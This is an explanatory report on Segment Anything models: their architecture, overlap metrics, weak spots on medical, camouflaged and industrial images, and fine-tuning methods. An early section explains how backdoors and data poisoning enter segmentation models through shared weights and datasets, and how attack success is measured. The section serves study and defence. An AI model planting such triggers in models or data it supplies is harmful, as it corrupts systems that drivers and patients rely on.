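# Customised image segmentation models: why users fine-tune them, and how poisoning and backdoors enter the supply chain

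## Segmentation models, fine-tuning and backdoors: the basics

Image segmentation is the computer vision task of dividing an image into regions by deciding what each pixel belongs to. The output is a segmentation mask, a map of which pixels belong to a given object or class. Driving systems use these masks to distinguish the road from pavements and people, and medical software uses them to outline organs and tumours.

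Developers once trained a separate model for nearly every segmentation task. Many now start from a general model that someone else has trained on a very large and varied set of images. The best known is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023 under a licence that lets anyone modify and share it. General models outline everyday objects well but do worse on specialised ones, so users fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of images and masks from their own field. Fine-tuning may adjust all of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) or, with methods such as adapters and LoRA, only a small added set. The general model with its published weights is called the base model, and a version adapted to a narrower task is called a customised model.

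Few users do all of this alone. They download weights from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people share models and datasets, and they often use other people's images and labels too. Anyone who supplies weights, images or labels can alter them first. The most important alteration here is the backdoor, behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that stays hidden until a particular pattern appears in an image.

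### Masks with and without class labels

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel one class from a fixed list. As *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains, the model computes a confidence for each class at each pixel, and the pixel takes the class with the highest value. A street scene becomes a complete map of classes such as road, sky, car and person. Some classes are countable objects, such as cars, and others are called "stuff", such as sky or grass. Because the map records only the class, two cars parked bumper to bumper appear as one patch of "car".

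SAM instead performs promptable segmentation. The user indicates an object with a prompt (a point, a box, a rough mask or, in some versions, text), and the model returns a mask that separates that object from everything else. If the user clicks on a dog, for example, the model returns a mask of the dog but no label.

The labels are missing because of how Meta collected its data. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, suggested that their annotators outline things they could name, but did not collect the names. The team generated the 1.1 billion masks in the published dataset, which cover 11 million images, by running SAM automatically over a grid of points in each image. A developer who wants classes has to get them from another source. To segment cats, for example, they can run a separate cat detector and use its boxes as prompts for SAM.

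An attacker can try to make a semantic segmentation model label a pedestrian as "road". SAM outputs masks without these labels, so Zhang, Tian and colleagues had to define their attacks on it by what the trigger does to the mask. The trigger distorts the mask, erases it, or produces one where there is no object.

### How SAM turns a click into a mask

SAM has three parts: an image encoder, a prompt encoder and a mask decoder.

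The image encoder turns a photograph into an embedding, a grid of numbers that summarises what the picture contains at each place. The encoder is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and computes how they relate to one another. According to the supplement to *Segment Anything* (2023), the embedding is 16 times smaller than the image along each side. *Towards Segment Anything Model (SAM) for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), a survey, gives its size as 64 by 64, so each cell stands for a square of 16 by 16 pixels in the encoder's input. The encoder computes the embedding before the user clicks on anything, so the embedding does not depend on where the user clicks.

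The prompt encoder converts the user's prompt into numbers that the decoder can combine with the embedding. For a point or a box, it encodes the position and adds a learned code for the type of prompt. Text goes through the text encoder from CLIP, an earlier model that relates pictures to words. Mintun and colleagues presented only preliminary results with text. A rough mask already has the layout of an image, so the prompt encoder shrinks it to the size of the embedding grid and adds it to the embedding cell by cell.

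The mask decoder receives the image embedding, the encoded prompt and an extra "output token", a vector that will represent the object to be segmented. Two transformer layers pass information back and forth between the prompt and the image. The decoder then enlarges the image embedding and turns the output token into a small classifier, which computes the probability that each location belongs to the object.

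A click on a shirt may refer to the shirt or to the person wearing it, and a model with a single output would learn to return an average of the two masks. SAM therefore produces three masks for an ambiguous prompt, each with a score estimating how well it fits. Training updates the model using only the mask with the smallest error, so the other two can represent other interpretations of the click.

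The three parts differ greatly in size. In the largest SAM, the image encoder has 632 million parameters and the mask decoder about 4 million, according to Brain Drip, an online course site and so a secondary source. Meta (2023) said at the launch that annotators had to be able to work with the model interactively, in a web browser on an ordinary processor, which explains the difference. The image encoder runs once per image and can do so in advance, but the prompt encoder and mask decoder run again at every click, together taking about 50 milliseconds. A larger decoder would therefore slow down every click, instead of lengthening a single wait per image as a larger encoder does.

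Every prompt on a given image uses the same embedding, so an attacker who alters the encoder can affect the answers to all of them.

### From SAM to SAM 3.1

SAM 2 (2024) extended SAM to video. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), its main addition is a memory bank that stores features of the chosen object from earlier frames. The model uses this memory as it processes the video frame by frame, so a user can mark an object once and the mask will follow it. Most of the attacks on SAM-type models discussed below target SAM 2 or models built on it.

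In SAM and SAM 2, a visual prompt selects a single object. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) also lets the user type a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", or draw a box around one example, and the model returns a separate mask for every match in the image or video. Points, boxes and masks still work for single objects. The model detects whether the concept is present separately from locating each instance. One component estimates the probability that the concept occurs anywhere in the image. Others estimate, for each candidate object, the probability that it matches if the concept is present. The candidate's final score is the product of the two probabilities. For video, a detector searches each new frame for matches while a tracker derived from SAM 2 carries existing masks forward.

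When a user gives SAM 3 a text prompt, that phrase serves as the name for each mask the model returns. SAM 3 still has no fixed list of classes and does not label every pixel.

The current version is SAM 3.1. Meta's page still listed it as the newest release in August 2026, and no report of a successor had appeared by early October. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), an announcement dated 27 March, describes it as a drop-in replacement for SAM 3 that can track up to 16 objects in a single pass, where SAM 3 needed one pass for each. Meta reports that this raises the speed on videos with a moderate number of objects from 16 to 32 frames per second on one high-end graphics processor. The changes affect speed and tracking much more than the range of things the model can recognise. Users have already begun customising it. In August the Hugging Face page for Meta's *SAM 3.1* listed 12 fine-tuned versions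 and about 79,000 downloads over the previous month.

### Measuring overlap

Researchers judge a mask by comparing it with a "true" mask, usually one that a person has drawn or checked. The two standard measures, intersection over union (IoU) and Dice, run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). IoU divides the number of pixels the two masks share by the number that lie in at least one of them. Dice divides twice the number of shared pixels by the sum of the two masks' sizes.

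Suppose a model marks 100 pixels, the true mask has 80, and 60 pixels are in both. The two masks together cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so IoU is 60/120 = 0.50. Dice is (2 × 60)/(100 + 80) = 120/180, or 0.67. Dice equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so it is higher than IoU except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. A Dice of 0.67 in one paper and an IoU of 0.50 in another may therefore describe equally good masks.

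Papers usually report mean IoU, but what they average over varies. Semantic segmentation papers normally average over classes, while Zhang, Sun and colleagues average over the frames of a video. They also report J&F, a video measure that averages IoU with a score for contour accuracy. The contour term in their printed formula reduces to Dice, which would put J&F at or above mean IoU, yet the J&F values in their main results are all lower. They presumably used a true contour measure to compute these values, as is usual for the benchmark they used.

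### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means altering training images or labels so that the model trained on them misbehaves. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. Poisoning can make a model worse in general, or it can plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor produces the result the attacker wants when a trigger appears in the input, and behaves normally otherwise. The trigger is a pattern or object that the attacker has chosen.

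Zhang, Tian and colleagues credit BadNets, a 2017 paper on image classifiers by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, as the first backdoor attack. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. A model trained on the mixture learns the ordinary task from the unaltered images, and from the altered ones it learns to predict the chosen class when the patch is present. In segmentation, an image has a mask that labels each pixel instead of a single label, so the attacker edits part of the mask, for instance by relabelling the pixels of a car as road and leaving the rest of the mask unchanged.

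Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but an attacker who controls the training can also use other methods. Zhang, Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker fine-tunes a published model with specially designed training objectives and then releases the weights, so the victim never handles a poisoned image.

Clean performance is a model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. A useful backdoor barely changes it, so ordinary testing gives little warning. In one experiment in *Poisoning the Pixels*, a driving-scene model trained on clean data had a mean IoU of 0.632 on ordinary images, while a version with a backdoor that relabels cars as road scored 0.631.

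Unlike a backdoor, an adversarial example requires no change to the model. The attacker alters an input at the time of use to exploit weaknesses the model already has. DarkSAM, an attack from 2024, does this to make SAM fail to segment what is in the picture. A backdoor can produce the same symptom, an empty mask, so the output alone may not show which attack has occurred. Checking where the weights came from can help against a backdoor but not against an adversarial example, which works on a genuine copy of the model.

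### What attack success rate counts

Researchers measure a backdoor's strength by its attack success rate (ASR), which is roughly how often a triggered input produces the attacker's result. In image classification, success is easy to count because the model either outputs the attacker's class or does not. A segmentation mask can be partly wrong, and papers on segmentation define success in at least three ways.

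For semantic models, Zhang, Tian and colleagues define ASR as the share of "victim" pixels, those whose labels the attacker wants to change, that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Which pixels count as victims depends on the attack. They may be all the pixels of the victim class, only those of one targeted car, or only those in the region where a non-existent object is supposed to appear.

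Zhang, Sun and colleagues use two other definitions of ASR. When the attacker wants an object to vanish, ASR is the share of video frames in which the predicted mask is completely empty. When the attacker wants a particular false shape, such as a circle in the middle of the frame, ASR is the IoU between the prediction and that shape, averaged over the frames. IoU would not work for vanishing objects because, with an empty target, it is zero if the prediction contains any pixels and undefined (zero divided by zero) if it contains none.

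The choice of metric can decide whether an attack looks highly effective or useless. Suppose an object covers 1,000 pixels in every frame of a video, and the trigger removes 950 of them from the predicted mask. The attack's success rate is 95% if measured by pixels removed but 0% if measured by frames with an empty mask, since 50 pixels remain in each frame. Or suppose the attacker wants a false mask of 100 pixels, and the model marks 90 of those along with 60 others. The model has marked 0.90 of the target pixels, but only 90/150, or 0.60, of the pixels it marked are in the target, and the IoU is 90/160, or 0.56. Percentages from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the metrics have the same name.

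Papers sometimes report an attack success rate without defining it. Zhang, Tian and colleagues report rates of about 0.91 for all three of their attacks on SAM 2, but their formula counts pixels predicted as a target class, and SAM 2 doesn't predict classes. They give no separate formula for these attacks, so it is unclear what the 0.91 measures.

An untampered model does not always score zero either. In one test by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, with a point as the user prompt, a clean SAM 2 returned an empty mask in 2.1% of frames. A conventional BadNets-style attack reached 3.5% in the same test, so the attack could have caused 1.4 percentage points of that.

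## Where general segmentation models fall short, and why

Researchers began testing SAM on specialised images within weeks of its release in 2023 and found that its accuracy depended heavily on the target. SAM outlined bones in hip X-rays well but did badly on the spine in MRI scans, missed many camouflaged animals, and tended to outline a whole product instead of the flaw in it. SAM 2 and SAM 3 have closed some of these gaps, but others are almost unchanged.

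### The first tests, in 2023

In *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis* (2023), Mazurowski, Dong and colleagues tested SAM on 28 tasks drawn from 19 public sets of radiological images. They computed the prompts from the true masks to imitate a user who knows where the object is. With a single prompt, IoU ranged from 0.1135 on spine MRI to 0.8650 on hip X-rays. SAM did best on objects with a clear outline, such as organs in CT scans, and poorly on brain tumours. Average IoU across the tasks was 0.46 with one point, 0.59 with one box, and 0.65 with a separate box around each part of the object.

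Although Meta had not trained SAM for medical work, it beat three earlier interactive methods on 24 of the 28 tasks when given one point per object. Additional points helped it very little, and two of the other methods overtook it once the user had supplied five.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Segment Anything Model for Medical Images?*. They merged 53 public datasets into COSMOS 1050K, which has about 1.05 million images and 6 million masks, covering 84 kinds of object and 18 modalities (types of scan or photograph). They tested SAM without prompts, with one, five or ten points, and with a box. It did worst without prompts and best with a box. For the largest SAM, average Dice rose from 0.568 with one point to 0.716 with ten.

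The two teams placed their points differently, which may explain why that rise seems to contradict the finding that extra clicks hardly help. Mazurowski and colleagues put each new click on the largest remaining error, while Huang and colleagues supplied all the points at once. Huang and colleagues also compared SAM's candidate masks with the true mask and scored only the best one, which a real user could not do. They left out very small objects, such as the cochlea, and scattered ones, such as breast cancer tissue, because they could not generate sensible prompts for them. Their averages are therefore probably higher than a hospital would get.

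*SAM Struggles in Concealed Scenes* (Ji, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested SAM without prompts on pictures of camouflaged animals. SAM produced masks for everything it could find in each picture, and only the mask closest to the correct one was scored. The score was the structure measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the shape and layout of two masks. The largest SAM scored 0.677 on CAMO, 0.781 on COD10K and 0.763 on NC4K, while the best specialised models of the time scored 0.876, 0.871 and 0.892. The paper also shows pictures, without scores, of SAM outlining a whole screw or bottle instead of the defect in it, and an organ instead of the lesion.

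*Segment Anything Is Not Always Perfect* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2023) did test SAM on industrial defects, again without prompts. It reports mean absolute error, which for a yes-or-no mask such as SAM's is the share of pixels that are wrong. On defects, the largest SAM had an error of 0.265, against 0.089 for the best specialised model. On polyps, which are growths in the bowel, the figures were 0.056 and 0.032. Missing a small target adds little to this error, since an empty mask for a polyp that fills 5% of the image has an error of 0.05. The error of 0.265 on defects therefore suggests that SAM was outlining large parts of the product. Nearly half of the benchmark's 2,492 images show no defect, and if the test included them, any mask SAM produced there added to the error.

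### How SAM 2 and SAM 3 do on these targets

Kazakov, Javat and Cakir (2026) compared unmodified SAM 3 with fine-tuned versions on five datasets in *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?*. They prompted the model with boxes computed from the true masks on the three medical datasets, and with class names on the other two. *Medical SAM3* (2026) makes a similar comparison on medical images with text prompts only. The table gives Dice scores from both papers. For *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?*, the last column gives the score of the best of the five fine-tuning methods tested.

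| Target | Prompt | Unmodified SAM 3 | Fine-tuned SAM 3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tumours, CT | Box | 0.790 | 0.865 | Kazakov and colleagues |
| Blood vessels, CT | Box | 0.225 | 0.610 | Kazakov and colleagues |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions, MRI | Box | 0.181 | 0.869 | Kazakov and colleagues |
| Fetal head | Text | 0.657 | 0.916 | *Medical SAM3* |
| Placental vessels | Text | 0.566 | 0.770 | *Medical SAM3* |
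| Glands in tissue slides | Text | 0.689 | 0.882 | *Medical SAM3* |
| Breast cancer tissue | Text | 0.163 | 0.438 | *Medical SAM3* |
| Land cover from above | Text | 0.541 | 0.630 | Kazakov and colleagues |
| Materials in photographs | Text | 0.507 | 0.716 | Kazakov and colleagues |

SAM 3 is as uneven on medical images as the first SAM was. *MedSAM3* (2025) reports that SAM 3 is fairly accurate on RIM-ONE (retinal photographs) but fails almost completely on DSB 2018 (cell nuclei) and RAVIR (retinal vessels). Models trained for a single task remain a serious alternative. In *Boundary-Aware Test-Time Adaptation for Zero-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2025), the original SAM averaged a Dice of 0.773 on four medical datasets. Conventional models trained on labelled images generally beat it, and fine-tuned versions of SAM beat both. The paper also gives SAM a mean IoU of 0.806 in the same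 test, but mean IoU cannot exceed mean Dice over the same masks, so the two figures must average over different things.

Newer versions of SAM have done worse than the first at segmenting camouflaged objects in some tests. *C3Net* (2025), which introduces a specialised camouflage model, reports a structure measure of 0.783 for SAM and 0.549 for SAM 2. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, prompted SAM 3 with the words "camouflaged object" and obtained scores barely above 0.5. They point out that an empty mask scores near 0.5 on this measure, so SAM 3 was returning almost nothing. SAM 2's score suggests that it also returned very little.

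| Model and conditions | CAMO | COD10K | NC4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, no prompt, best mask picked using the true one | 0.677 | 0.781 | 0.763 |
| Best specialised model in 2023 | 0.876 | 0.871 | 0.892 |
| SAM 3, text prompt | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.517 |
| ConceptSeg-R1 (a language model in front of unmodified SAM 3) | 0.849 | 0.895 | 0.902 |
| SAM 3, all weights fine-tuned | 0.901 | 0.886 | 0.901 |

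The first two rows come from Ji, Fan and colleagues and the rest from Wu and colleagues. The SAM and SAM 3 rows can't be compared fairly, because SAM had help choosing its mask.

On overhead images, the best fine-tuned SAM 3 reaches a Dice score of only 0.630, which is 0.089 higher than the unmodified model's. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from the task or its labels rather than from a lack of customisation.

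The recent evidence on industrial images is thinner. *XCT-SAM* (2026) visually compares masks of pores in X-ray CT scans of industrial parts. MedSAM, a version of SAM fine-tuned on medical images, missed many of the smaller pores that a model adapted to such scans found. A model customised for one field evidently cannot be relied on in another. According to *Zero-Shot Learning in Industrial Scenarios* (2026), industrial inspection has also lacked a common dataset covering many kinds of product. The paper assembles one of more than 80,000 samples from 18 existing defect datasets.

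### Unfamiliar images, faint edges and thin structures

The usual but incomplete explanation for these failures is that Meta trained SAM on photographs, which look nothing like a CT slice. X-rays look nothing like ordinary photographs either, yet SAM scored higher on them than on any other modality in the COSMOS tests. SAM can also fail on ordinary photographs. *Don't waste SAM* (Abou Baker and Handmann, 2026) tested the original SAM on pictures of rubbish, which resemble its training images, and still concluded that fine-tuning was crucial. The objects in these pictures overlap, bend, let light through and blend into the background.

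Huang and colleagues found no link between Dice and modality, but their method could hardly have detected one. They gave each modality a number and computed a rank correlation, although modalities have no natural order. Their average Dice scores do vary by modality, from above 0.90 on colonoscopy and tissue slides to much lower values elsewhere.

More exactly, the weakness may depend on which things the training masks mark as objects. Ji, Li and colleagues found that SAM could not segment shadows even with many clicks, and suggested that its training data had biased it towards foreground objects. They offered a similar reason for its weaker results on crops, which usually count as background. A scratch or a tumour is also much less like the objects in everyday photographs than the product or organ around it is.

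Faint edges have the best statistical support of all the causes. Huang and colleagues measured 191,779 anatomical structures and correlated their properties with SAM's Dice score. With one point as the prompt, the largest SAM's score had a correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) of 0.54 with the difference in brightness between the structure and its surroundings, and −0.52 with the complexity of its outline. Mazurowski and colleagues noticed behaviour that would produce this result, as SAM's preferred mask usually covered a connected region of similar brightness and stopped where the brightness changed. If a tumour and the tissue around it are the same shade of grey, there is no such change to stop at. Camouflage poses the same problem in colour, and Ji, Fan and colleagues show SAM failing on a mantis on a leaf and a seahorse in orange coral. *Evaluating Large and Lightweight Vision Models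 for Irregular Component Segmentation* (2026), on electronic waste, also reports that low contrast, overlapping boundaries and unusual shapes can degrade SAM's masks.

General models can segment thin structures poorly even when the contrast is good. SAM 3 scored 0.225 on blood vessels even with a perfect box. One likely reason is the size of the embedding cells. According to Wu and colleagues, SAM 3 turns an input of 1,008 by 1,008 pixels into a grid of 72 by 72, so each cell stands for 14 by 14 pixels. A vessel three pixels wide fills about a fifth of each cell it runs straight through, and the later stages have to recover the vessel's edges from those cells.

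Part of the low score comes from the metric. If the model draws a three-pixel-wide vessel one pixel too far to the left, only two of the three pixels overlap at each point, and Dice falls to 0.67. The same shift on an organ 100 pixels wide gives 0.99. Fine-tuning raised the vessel score only to 0.610, while the score for sclerosis lesions rose from 0.181 to 0.869 in the same study, so some of the difficulty with vessels persists after training.

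The evidence that small size alone reduces accuracy is weaker. Mazurowski and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between the average size of the objects in a dataset and SAM's accuracy. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 with a point prompt and 0.4 with a box prompt. But they had removed the smallest objects, so the true effect may be larger.

### Points, boxes and names

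Mazurowski and colleagues note that a click on the dead tissue at the core of a brain tumour could refer to that tissue, the whole tumour, one half of the brain, the brain or the head. When they always chose the most accurate of SAM's three masks, average IoU with a single point rose from 0.46 to 0.51. Prompting with a box instead gave a higher average, 0.59.

The Dice scores below, from Huang and colleagues, show how much a tight box improves segmentation of particular objects by the largest version of the original SAM.

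| Object | One point | Tight box |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney, CT | 0.877 | 0.933 |
| Polyp, colonoscopy | 0.860 | 0.910 |
| Kidney tumour, CT | 0.673 | 0.907 |
| Left atrium of the heart, CT | 0.369 | 0.872 |
| Pancreas, CT | 0.396 | 0.759 |
| Brain tumour, T1-weighted MRI | 0.402 | 0.715 |
| Muscle of the left ventricle, CT | 0.280 | 0.635 |

A box nearly closes the gap for the kidney tumour and the left atrium. SAM could already outline them, but the point had not specified what to outline. A box leaves much more error on the brain tumour, which often has no sharp edge, and on the heart muscle, which surrounds a chamber that the box also takes in. A box around a branching blood vessel has the same weakness, because most of what it encloses is not vessel.

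These boxes are also more accurate than the ones people draw. When Huang and colleagues randomly moved or enlarged them by 20 to 30 pixels, average Dice fell by 24 percentage points. Shifting a single-point prompt by the same amount lowered it by 15 percentage points. SAM 3's score of 0.790 on colon tumours also relied on boxes taken from the true masks, so it is close to the best a user could expect from box prompts.

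SAM 3 lets the user type a name instead of pointing, but it can outline an object correctly and still give it the wrong name. *TAG* (2026) measured the effect of these labelling errors on ADE20K, a benchmark of everyday scenes where every pixel has a class. Correcting SAM 3's category labels while leaving its masks unchanged raised mean IoU by 47.2 percentage points. In one example, SAM 3 traced a cushion almost perfectly, with an IoU of 0.932, but labelled it a pillow.

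Medical terms make the problem worse. *Medical SAM3* attributes the base model's collapse on two sets of polyp images to a weak link between text and image. The fine-tuned version scored 0.879 and 0.861 on them from text alone. The original SAM had scored 0.910 on polyps using a box prompt, in a collection that included images from both sources, so outlining polyps was not the main obstacle.

The wording of a prompt matters even when the model has the relevant information. On COD10K, SAM 3 returned a detection on 2% of the images when prompted with "camouflaged object" and on 67% when prompted with the animal's name. On images of transparent objects, "glass" worked 93% of the time and "see-through object" 1%. Wu and colleagues traced the effect of wording to SAM 3's presence score, which estimates whether the concept is in the image at all. When the score is low, the model suppresses every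 candidate.

SAM 3 also computes a map of the concept over the whole image, and Wu and colleagues examined this map before the model applied the presence score. For "camouflaged object", the map had an IoU of 0.473, compared with 0.010 for the final detections. For "camouflaged animal", the map reached 0.767. SAM 3 can thus locate many of these animals and then discard the result. Fixing the presence score at its maximum recovers most of the loss, but on images without the requested concept, the rate at which SAM 3 correctly returned no mask fell from 99.6% to 22.4%.

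### Volumes, and images that nobody prompts

A CT or MRI scan is a volume, which software displays as a stack of slices. Over a million of the images in COSMOS 1050K are slices from 8,653 volumes, about 116 per volume. The original SAM treats each slice as a separate picture, so a user segmenting an organ has to supply a prompt for every slice that contains it, and the model cannot use neighbouring slices to locate an unclear edge. One organ can also appear as two separate patches in a slice. Mazurowski and colleagues found that SAM, given one prompt, usually outlined only one of them.

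SAM 2's memory, designed for video, can carry a mask from one slice of a scan to the next. *SAMRI-3D* (2026) adapts SAM 2 to use information from the whole MRI volume. On eight datasets it was not trained on, it averaged a Dice score of 0.79, significantly better than unmodified SAM 2, but its lead over a fine-tuned baseline was not statistically significant. The result therefore supports adaptation in general more than it supports using the whole volume.

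The need for a prompt is harmless when a person is working on one image. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, three doctors took an average of 4.27 minutes to annotate an image from scratch and 2.96 minutes to correct SAM's masks, and the corrected annotations were slightly better. Prompting becomes a serious limit when there are many objects or nobody is there to give prompts. The aerial dataset iSAID, which *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) uses to test SAM 3, has 655,451 labelled objects in 2,806 images, an average of about 234 per image.

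A point or a box tells the model that an object is present, so the user must already have found the defect. On a production line there may be no one to mark defects, and most parts have none. SAM's automatic mode needs no prompt but outlines whatever it finds, as the tests on industrial defects show. *IP-SAM* (2026) adapts SAM for use without prompts and tests it on camouflaged objects. SAM 3 eases the problem because the user can give the same phrase for every image, provided the model responds to it.

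### Whether newer versions make customisation unnecessary

Each version of SAM has extended what users can do without training, so one could reasonably expect the next to remove the need for fine-tuning. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) cites a comparison in which SAM 3 beat SAM 2 on most 3D medical tasks using only point and box prompts. On colon tumours, fine-tuning adds 0.075 to SAM 3's Dice score, which may not justify the work if a doctor will correct the mask anyway.

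ConceptSeg-R1 is even stronger evidence. It leaves SAM 3's weights unchanged and puts a multimodal language model, which handles both images and text, in front of it. On COD10K and NC4K, it matches or slightly beats a fully fine-tuned SAM 3. However, Wu and colleagues measured about 5 seconds per query, against 0.14 seconds for SAM 3 alone, and it never reported that a concept was absent when it was. Users also still have to trust third-party weights, including those of the added language model.

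Newer general models have not steadily reduced the need for adaptation. In the *C3Net* test, SAM 2 scored below SAM on camouflage. SAM 3.1 responds to difficult concepts much as SAM 3 does. Wu and colleagues found that both return a detection for 99% of images when the prompt names an ordinary object, but for only 2% when it asks for salient or camouflaged objects (these are medians over several datasets). Both respond on over 90% of images when asked for glass, mirrors or shadows, but fine-tuning still cut SAM 3's error rate on one shadow benchmark from 12.6% to 4.0%.

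SAM 3's failure on the two medical targets, even with a perfect box, is the best evidence against the objection. Better language understanding cannot help, because the box already marks the target's location. More varied training data might help, and Meta could include such scans in a future version. For now, users may not need a customised model if their object has clear boundaries and they have time to draw boxes, but they still need one for sclerosis lesions or fine vessels.

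### What the user lacks

Prompting a model with an object's name, and then with a tight box around the object in the same image, helps to show what the model is missing. For polyps, the name fails but the box works, so the model lacks a link between the word and the appearance. Training can then focus on the parts of the model that match text to image regions. *MedSAM3*, for example, fine-tunes SAM 3's detector and leaves its image and text encoders frozen.

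SAM 3 often has a usable segmentation map for camouflaged animals, but the user has no way to extract it. Wu and colleagues trained a new branch to produce the map and a separate component to decide whether the concept is present. Together, they add 2.9% to SAM 3's size and raise the structure measure on COD10K to 0.933.

General models fail on sclerosis lesions and vessels even when given the box, so they lack the ability to outline them. For these targets, training has to change how the model represents the image, how it draws the mask, or both. Kazakov and colleagues added trainable parts to the image encoder and the mask decoder at the same time, so their results do not show which mattered more.

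When a point prompt is ambiguous, the user and the model have no agreed meaning for it. Training examples in which a click on a tumour always means the whole tumour can teach the model that convention. For volumes, the model lacks a connection between slices, so it needs added components that pass information along the stack.

A factory that inspects parts automatically has no user to prompt the model. It can train a separate detector to draw box prompts, or train the prompt itself, as a small set of numbers that replaces the user's click and stays the same for every image.

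## How segmentation models are customised

Methods of fine-tuning a segmentation model differ mainly in which weights they train. With SAM 3, the user can retrain all 840 million weights in the part that segments still images, or keep them fixed and train a few thousand new parameters.

The table lists the changes from largest to smallest. The counts for SAM 3 come from Kazakov and colleagues, while the adapter and learned prompt are made-up examples of a plausible size. The file sizes are based on four bytes per number. Many people store weights in two bytes each, which halves the file sizes.

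| Method | Frozen | Numbers trained | Resulting file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning (SAM 3) | Nothing | 840 million | A complete model, 3.4 GB |
| Mask decoder only (original SAM) | Image and prompt encoders | About 4 million | A replacement decoder, 16 MB |
| Adapters (example) | All original weights | 5.2 million | Small added networks, 21 MB |
| LoRA at rank 8 (SAM 3) | All original weights | 4.3 million | Pairs of narrow matrices, 17 MB |
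| Learned prompt (example) | All original weights | 5,120 | A few vectors, 20 KB |

Each of the four smaller files works only with the base model, so the user needs a copy of both. Some people instead publish a complete model that already includes the change, in which case the user can't tell from the file size how they made it.

### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight and produces a new copy of the model as large as the original. Training needs far more memory than running the model because, for each weight, the graphics processor typically stores the weight itself, the latest correction and two running averages of past corrections. For 840 million weights that comes to about 13 GB, and the processor also has to keep intermediate results for every image. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of SAM3 for Prompt-Driven Surgical Concept Segmentation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues,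 2026) puts the typical requirement at about 80 GB, which only expensive data-centre processors offer.

Researchers tried this method soon after SAM appeared. *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhang, Shen and Jiao, 2024) describes an early test in which the method raised SAM's Dice score on skin cancer from 0.813 to 0.888. It also describes MedSAM, a far larger attempt. MedSAM's developers collected more than a million pairs of images and masks from 11 types of scan, froze only the small prompt encoder, and trained the image encoder and mask decoder. MedSAM's median Dice was 0.984 on polyps and 0.940 on bleeding inside the skull, but 0.815 on collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It struggled with branching vessels and, like SAM, processed 3D scans one slice at a time.

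In the COSMOS study, Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning SAM on specific medical tasks raised average Dice by 4.39% with a small image encoder and 6.68% with the largest. They cite a much bigger improvement for MedSAM, 22.51% over the original SAM's average of 58.52%. The two results come from different image collections, so they do not show that MedSAM's training was better.

The closest equivalent for SAM 3 is *Medical SAM3*. Its developers updated every weight using 76,956 images and 263,705 masks from 33 public datasets, on four processors with 80 GB of memory each. They let the early layers of the image encoder change less than the later ones, reasoning that early layers detect edges and textures, which are useful in any kind of image.

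With text prompts, average Dice rose from 0.540 to 0.770 on ten tasks from the training datasets, and from 0.119 to 0.739 on seven datasets excluded from training. The second gain is larger because unmodified SAM 3 scored so low on those seven, which include the two polyp datasets where it failed to connect the word with the image. Still, the 0.739 score on the excluded datasets is good evidence that the model did not just memorise its training data.

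### Training only the mask decoder

An option that takes less compute is to freeze SAM's image and prompt encoders and train only the mask decoder. Because the image encoder does not change, its embedding of each training image stays the same, so the user can compute the embeddings once, save them, and train the decoder without running the large encoder again.

Training only the decoder can teach the model which object a click refers to, or where users in a field normally draw a boundary. But the decoder works from the embedding, so if the embedding does not distinguish a tumour from the tissue around it, this training cannot restore the missing information.

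An experiment in *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* fits this explanation. SAM 3's detector contains the parts that locate objects and draw their masks. The researchers trained the detector alone, the whole model, or adapters in the image encoder, each time using MRI scans of 85 patients whose cancer had spread to the brain. They used the word "lesion" and a box around one example as prompts. The last column gives the distance, in voxels (3D pixels), within which 95% of the errors in the boundary's position fall, so lower is better.

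| Part trained | Dice | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.773 | 4.24 |
| Detector only | 0.764 | 6.22 |
| Whole model | 0.792 | 6.81 |
| Adapters in the image encoder | 0.830 | 5.42 |

Training the detector lowered Dice slightly, although a difference of 0.009 on one dataset could be chance. Adapters did best, which suggests that the image encoder needed to change. Full fine-tuning changed the encoder too but gained much less. The paper attributes this to overfitting, in which a model with many adjustable weights learns accidental details of a small training set. All three methods also increased the boundary error, which a user who checked only Dice would have missed.

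### Adapters and the example of SAM-Adapter

An adapter is a small network that the user inserts into a frozen model. It usually reduces a long vector to a short one, applies a simple nonlinear function, and expands the result to the original length. An adapter that reduces 1,280 numbers to 64 and expands them again has 2 × 1,280 × 64 = 163,840 weights. Putting one in each of 32 layers gives the 5.2 million weights in the first table. Because of the nonlinear function, an adapter cannot be merged into the existing weights, so the user needs software that runs it in the right place.

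Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SAM Fails to Segment Anything?*, introduced SAM-Adapter less than two weeks after Meta released SAM. They froze the largest version of SAM's image encoder and added information to it in three steps:

1. They computed two descriptions of each image and added them together. One was an encoding of its patches. The other contained its high-frequency components, the fine detail that remains after removing gradual changes in brightness.
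2. For each layer of the encoder, a separate small network converted this sum into a short vector. After a nonlinear function, a second network, which all the layers shared, expanded the vector to the width that the encoder uses.
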